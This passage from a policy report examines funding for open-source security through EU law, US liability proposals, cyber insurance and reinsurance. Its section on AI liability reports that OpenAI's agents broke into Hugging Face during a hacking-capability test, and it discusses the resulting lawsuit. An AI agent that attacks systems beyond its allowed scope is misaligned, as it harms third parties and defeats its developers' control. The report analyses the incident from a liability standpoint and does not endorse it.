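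This protects most volunteers, but some cases are uncertain. A maintainer may count as commercial if they charge more for technical support than it costs to provide, or if they take donations above the project's costs in order to make a profit. Paid support is one of the few ways to earn a living from a library, so some maintainers will need legal advice before they accept a company's money.

The act created a separate category, called stewards, for foundations and companies that give sustained support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. The PHP Foundation would probably be a steward. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report attacks on software they help to develop. The act exempts stewards from its fines.

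OSI had worried that setting up and running a steward in Europe could be too hard. In June 2026, the Commission promised a toolkit for starting one and a study of a single EU rulebook for foundations. OSI believes these measures will help, but neither would fund the staff who write the policies and answer the authorities. Regular funding from manufacturers can help bring a project's foundation under the steward rules, because the act treats such funding as a sign that the software is meant for commercial use. The duties are light enough that this shouldn't deter many foundations.

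### Could stewards sell security attestations?

The act's most promising source of money for open-source projects is a voluntary security attestation, a formal assessment of whether a project meets some or all of the act's requirements. Manufacturers could use it for their due diligence instead of each checking the project themselves. Manufacturers, users and governments could all pay for these attestations.

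If an attestation costs $20,000, about as much as an average Alpha-Omega audit in 2025, and 100 manufacturers use the library, each could pay $300 and save many hours of its own checking. The steward would collect $30,000 and have $10,000 left for fixes. Across 10,000 projects, that would come to $100 million a year, more than three times what companies and governments paid for open-source security in 2025.

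This example is optimistic. If the attestation is public, a manufacturer can rely on it without paying, which is the same free riding as before. A steward could publish the result and sell the detailed evidence, but some manufacturers would rely on the result alone. Many small libraries also have no steward to sell anything. And attestations might reward projects that are already in good order, while the projects with the most flaws would need money for repairs before they could pass.

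The attestations also need a further legal act from the Commission, which the European Parliament and the member states then have two months to block. The Commission promised in June 2026 to speed this up. OSI had asked the Commission to treat attestations as a source of income for stewards, but OSI's summary is inconsistent on whether the Commission mentioned funding. No programme seems to be running yet, so fees are unlikely to pay for many fixes before 2028.

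### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives victims a right to compensation and counts software as a product, including software that a customer downloads or uses online. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, it was unclear whether software counted. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

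Liability is strict, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act notes that a manufacturer may also be liable if its failure to provide security updates caused the harm. It can't avoid liability by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw. If the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that it was defective, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could make a victim's case easier to win.

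Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in an open-source library to shut down a family's heating controller in January, and the pipes burst. The family can claim the €20,000 repair cost from the controller's manufacturer, but not from the volunteers who wrote the library, because the directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer is liable for the free component as if it had written the code. This is a good way to divide responsibility, since the manufacturer chose the library, earned money from the product, and could have tested it.

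However, the directive covers only some of the harm that software flaws cause. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data, but not for property or data used only for work. If the same library let thieves steal €20 million from a bank, the bank would have to rely on its contract with the seller, which probably limits what the seller owes. So the directive will matter most to makers of consumer devices, and it won't cover much of the damage from flaws in servers and business software.

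### The American proposal

American software companies can usually disclaim most liability in their contracts, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses unless a contract provides for them. In March 2023, President Biden's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* proposed that Congress stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability and set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. The administration wanted to put responsibility on companies that sell finished products, not on the open-source developers whose components they use.

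The strategy also proposed a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that could show they had developed their software securely. This would make the law easier for companies to accept, but it would also encourage them to work to the safe harbour's checklist. If the checklist didn't mention upstream work, they could ignore that work and still be protected.

Congress doesn't appear to have passed a software liability law, and President Trump's administration has cancelled even the standard security statements for federal suppliers. A federal liability law is therefore very unlikely to produce money within a year.

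### What if an AI model does the harm?

AI developers could face a different kind of liability, for damage their models do to other people's systems. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in during a test of their hacking ability. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

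In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they wouldn't begin until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it at once.

In principle, this kind of liability could fund hardening better than liability for software sellers, because there are few leading AI companies, and two companies can reach an agreement much more easily than 200. Suppose the $1.2 billion programme prevented $4 billion of harm from AI-assisted attacks, and the law charged each of three companies with a fifth of that harm. The programme would save each company $800 million, less than it cost, so none would pay for it alone. But any two could split the cost at $600 million each and come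 out $200 million ahead.

But the draft act would create far less liability than that. When a criminal deliberately uses a model to break into a bank, the model isn't acting in an unintended way. Developers also couldn't easily be held liable for attacks that use another company's open-weight model. Isolating and monitoring their own agents better would usually cost developers less than repairing every library the agents might attack, and it is probably what a court would expect of them.

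If California wins money, it would not have to give any to open-source projects. A settlement could reserve some for them, as American opioid settlements reserved money for treating addiction, but the state would have to ask for that. Hugging Face and its users would have a stronger claim to compensation.

### How much would reach upstream projects?

Liability could easily lead to enough spending in total. If 20,000 manufacturers each spent an extra $50,000 a year on the security of their open-source components, the total would be $1 billion a year. Both numbers are guesses, but neither seems too high for a market the size of the EU.

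Most of that money would stay inside the manufacturers or go to lawyers, consultants and vendors. In the survey by Boysel and colleagues, only 4 percent of the cash that organisations could trace went directly to maintainers. At that rate, upstream maintainers would receive $40 million of the $1 billion. That would more than double what companies and governments paid for open-source security in 2025, but cover only a small part of the cost of hardening. The duty to share fixes would also add some useful code, though its value is harder to estimate.

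Liability brings in new money, because companies that ignored their dependencies will have to start spending on them, but it works slowly. Some manufacturers will prepare early because a product they design now may still be on sale in 2028, but they have little reason to pay for upstream fixes in the first half of 2027 when they could wait. Court cases are slower still, and a company may not change its behaviour until it sees a competitor lose one.

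A legislature could direct more of the money upstream by changing what earns a company protection. For example, a manufacturer could get a lower fine for a flaw in an open-source component if the manufacturer had already paid into a repair fund for the projects it uses, or contributed security fixes that those projects accepted. In the earlier example, 200 sellers paying $1,000 each would raise $200,000, which is twice the price of the upstream fix and a twentieth of what they would spend on private patches.

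The discount should apply only to fines, so that victims would still receive full compensation, and only to flaws the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have known about. If it also covered known flaws, a company could pay $1,000 and leave one in its product. EU rules already require authorities to consider all relevant circumstances when setting a fine, so authorities could perhaps credit upstream work without a new law. They can't do so before the main duties apply in December 2027, but an announcement in early 2027 would give manufacturers a reason to start paying sooner.

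## Could insurers pay?

Cyber insurers already pay for some of the damage that software flaws cause, so they save money when somebody fixes one. A charge of about 6 percent on the world's cyber insurance premiums would raise $1 billion. But a single insurer has little reason to pay for upstream fixes, because most of the benefit goes to its competitors and to uninsured organisations.

### Why shared code is hard to insure

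A company that buys cyber insurance pays a yearly premium, and the insurer covers certain losses up to a limit. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) divides this cover into two types. First-party cover pays for the company's own losses, such as the cost of restoring data or income lost while its systems are down. Third-party cover pays for claims by others, such as customers whose data leaked. The most expensive claims in 2025 came from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and averaged $269,000 each at the insurer Coalition.

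Insurance works well when losses average out. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of an attack that costs $250,000. The insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $25 million. If the attacks are unrelated, it will get between 80 and 120 claims in about 19 years out of 20, so premiums of $50 million would comfortably cover the claims.

Now suppose all 10,000 use the same library, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that attackers exploit a flaw in it against all of them. The average loss is still $25 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it owes $2.5 billion, or 50 years of premiums. Signing up more customers who use the library only increases that potential loss.

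Insurers call this accumulation risk, and Currat and colleagues list flaws in open-source software among its causes. Real attacks rarely hit everyone, but insurers can't easily tell who is exposed. After the PHP emergency, the risk analysis firm CyberCube warned that many products contain PHP without their owners knowing it (Howard 2026, *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*). *Cyber's great contradiction*, published by Insurance Business, cites modelling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re in which a single malware attack costs insurers as much as a full year of cyber premiums worldwide.

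Insurers protect themselves with coverage limits and exclusions, and pass much of their risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. They also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a disaster happens. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that insurers placed more than $1.3 billion of these bonds for cyber risks in 2025. So investors will take on cyber risk at this scale, but their money pays for damage, not for fixes.

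### What share of premiums is a billion dollars?

Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects worldwide cyber premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026 and $17.1 billion in 2027. On the 2026 figure, the share needed is:

$1 billion ÷ $16.4 billion ≈ 6.1%

A company whose policy costs $10,000 would pay another $610. Prices fell by about 13 percent in 2025 and 5 percent in 2026, so the charge would roughly cancel out the 2026 cut.

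Insurers would struggle to absorb the cost. In the United States, claims took 53 percent of premiums in 2025. If that share holds worldwide, and commissions, staff and other costs take a further 30 percent (a guess), insurers keep about $2.8 billion a year. A billion dollars would be more than a third of that, so they would pass most of it on to customers.

Higher prices could drive some customers away. Only 10 to 20 percent of small and medium-sized firms have cyber insurance, and in a survey that Currat and colleagues cite, price was the most common reason for not buying it. A charge on policies would fall only on firms careful enough to buy insurance, while uninsured firms would get the fixes for free. A levy on all software sales is fairer in this respect and needs a much lower rate.

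### When does prevention pay for an insurer?

An insurer gains from paying for a fix if its own claims fall by more than the fix costs. Suppose a fix costs $100,000 and prevents an expected $1 million in claims across all insurers. The table shows the result for an insurer with 5 percent of the market.

| Who pays for the fix | Cost to this insurer | Claims it avoids | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
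| This insurer alone | $100,000 | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| A competitor | Nothing | $50,000 | +$50,000 |
| All insurers, by market share | $5,000 | $50,000 | +$45,000 |

The fix would save the industry ten times its cost, but this insurer would lose money by paying for it alone. Sharing the cost through a joint fund would make it worthwhile for every insurer. If the fund were voluntary, some insurers could benefit without contributing, but a compulsory charge on every policy would prevent this.

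In this example, an insurer needs more than 10 percent of the market to gain by paying alone. Munich Re, the market leader, wrote $1.7 billion in cyber premiums in 2025. Its *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) estimates the total market at nearly $15 billion, which gives Munich Re a share of about 11 percent. Its net gain from paying alone would be about $13,000.

Reinsurers are better placed to cooperate. Insurers passed on 50 to 75 percent of cyber premiums to reinsurers between 2022 and 2024, Currat and colleagues report, and the top five reinsurers had 62 percent of cyber premiums in 2025. If that means 62 percent of the premiums passed on, those five carry roughly 31 to 47 percent of the whole cyber insurance market. Together they would then save at least $310,000 in claims from the $100,000 fix, and only five companies would have to agree.

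But even the industry as a whole would get only a small part of the benefit, because insurance covers only about 1 percent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. At that rate, the $1.2 billion hardening programme would have to prevent $120 billion of damage before insurers broke even. The 1 percent figure is rough, since estimates of total losses range from about $1 trillion to over $10 trillion a year. The insured share is probably higher for attacks on large companies, most of which have cover. If it were 10 percent, insurers would break even once the programme had prevented $12 billion of damage.

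Insurers also can't keep all the savings. When claims fall, they compete for customers by cutting prices, so much of the benefit goes to policyholders at the next renewal. Fixing widely shared code does give insurers one lasting advantage, because they need to set aside less capital for a disaster.

### Crash tests and fire laboratories

Insurers have paid for shared safety work before. Fire insurers helped start Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment, and American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. Drivers benefit from safer cars whether or not their own insurer contributed.

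Car insurers have a stronger reason to fund safety testing than cyber insurers do. Most American drivers must have insurance, so the industry would otherwise pay for a large share of the losses that safer cars prevent. Crash tests are also fairly cheap compared with the improvements they lead to. When a car does badly, its manufacturer pays for the redesign because it wants to sell the next model. Fixing an open-source library may fall to a volunteer, so an institute that tested open-source code would have to pay for repairs too.

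It is unclear whether any insurer has funded upstream open-source security. None was among the seven donors that gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in March 2026. Cyber insurers pay for prevention, but mainly for their own customers. Coalition's *WP2Shell Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* describes how the insurer warned affected policyholders on July 17 about two flaws in WordPress, open-source software for building websites. Attackers could combine the flaws to take over a site. The warning was useful to Coalition's customers, but WordPress also sent out the fix through automatic updates, which protected uninsured sites too.

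Some insurers give discounts to firms with good security. However, interviews by Currat and colleagues suggest that policyholders gain little from improving their security beyond a certain level. A firm that paid the maintainers of its dependencies would probably get no discount, even though the payments would reduce the insurer's risk.

### How have insurers responded to AI?

Insurers have not raised prices much in response to the many flaws AI has found. American cyber insurance prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row in early 2026, even though the number of claims rose 20 percent in 2025. Those cuts came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so they are little evidence of how insurers judge it. Swiss Re expects prices to fall more slowly in 2026, mainly because American insurers are under pressure to stay profitable, and says AI-related claims are still limited.

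Exclusions haven't changed much either. Cyber policies commonly exclude war, attacks by foreign states, and failures of infrastructure such as power grids. Currat and colleagues found that most did not yet exclude AI risks, and Munich Re saw no need for broad exclusions. The research organisation RAND later examined American insurers' filings and found that some exclude AI losses but most don't mention them (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). This omission can lead to disputes over whether a policy covers a loss.

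Some insurers include patching conditions in their policies. One of Chubb's policy clauses gives customers 45 days to patch a published flaw, Hinton (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*. Many companies take longer. The median company rated by Moody's takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws on its systems that attackers are known to exploit. In a Chainguard survey, 54 percent of security leaders said their organisations knowingly leave serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, Hinton (2026) reports in *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open*. Chainguard sells software meant to solve this problem, but the result is plausible.

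An insurer's patching deadline gets customers to install fixes but doesn't fund the work of writing them. The deadline also gets harder to meet as AI increases the number of patches. A customer might manage to install 50 urgent patches a year, but if it had to install 500, it might need to hire more staff or give up its cover.

Few claims from the PHP emergency had arrived by early November. Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, expects claims to arrive weeks after the attacks. Crashing a vulnerable server is easy, but taking control of it is harder, partly because modern systems keep changing the memory addresses an attacker needs. An attack that works on one version of PHP may also fail on another. Once in control, thieves still need time to steal data or demand a ransom. The wait may be shorter than Henriques expects, since the training company OffSec says researchers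 have already built attacks that get past the changing addresses.

The reinsurance broker Marsh Re said the first losses came mainly from organisations that shut down their systems as a precaution (Cueto 2026, *PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy triggers*). Insurance may not cover these losses. Crawford, a company that handles insurance claims, warned that taking systems offline to patch them doesn't automatically count as a covered loss (Recamara 2026, *Critical PHP flaws put cyber policy waiting periods and security conditions*). Cover for lost income also usually starts only after a waiting period of some hours. If insurers pay little for these shutdowns, they will have little reason to pay to prevent future ones.

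### Could a government backstop require payments for prevention?

A backstop is a government promise to pay part of the insured losses from a disaster too large for insurers. The reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics argued in September 2026 that private companies cannot bear the losses when an extreme cyber event hits many policyholders at once. They called for combining public money, insurance and investors' money, according to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*. Currat and colleagues similarly suggest that public-private pools may be necessary for risks such as attacks by foreign states.

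A backstop on its own would weaken insurers' incentive to prevent attacks. Suppose an attack through a shared library would cost insurers $16 billion, and the government agrees to pay everything above $10 billion. Preventing the attack would then save insurers $10 billion instead of $16 billion, and save taxpayers the other $6 billion. The government could reasonably ask for something in return.

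No proposal seems to make a backstop conditional on paying for upstream fixes, but the condition would be simple to write. Insurers that wanted the protection would pay a fee into a repair fund. American cyber premiums were about $9.46 billion in 2025, so a 2.5 percent fee would raise about $237 million a year. That is slightly more than the $213 million maximum of the contract for verified fixes of serious flaws.

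Money spent on fixes can't be used to pay claims, so taxpayers would carry the whole risk of a disaster. This is fair to taxpayers only if the fixes reduce the government's expected payout by at least their cost. If a disaster would cost the government $6 billion on average, $237 million of fixes would have to cut its probability by about four percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 6 percent, over the life of the programme. That is a demanding standard, although the fixes would also prevent many uninsured losses.

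A federal backstop would probably come too late for the first year of hardening. Congress created one for terrorism in November 2002, 14 months after the September 11 attacks. Congress didn't charge insurers in advance for that protection, so a repair fee would be new, and insurers could resist it.

### What could insurers pay within a year?

A compulsory charge could raise the $1 billion, and the money would come in quickly once the charge took effect. If policies renewed evenly through the year and customers paid the whole charge at renewal, half the money would arrive in the first six months. But American states regulate insurance, so a nationwide charge would need an act of Congress or agreement among the states, and other countries would need their own laws. The charge would therefore start too late, for much the same reason as a levy on software.

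A voluntary fund run by the largest reinsurers could start sooner. If it raised 0.5 percent of worldwide cyber premiums, it would have $82 million a year, three times the high estimate of what companies and governments paid for open-source security in 2025. That is only 8 percent of a billion dollars, but nearly all of it would probably be new money. Insurers could also help choose the projects, because their scans show which software many of their customers use. To get fixes made upstream, the fund would have to pay engineers and maintainers.
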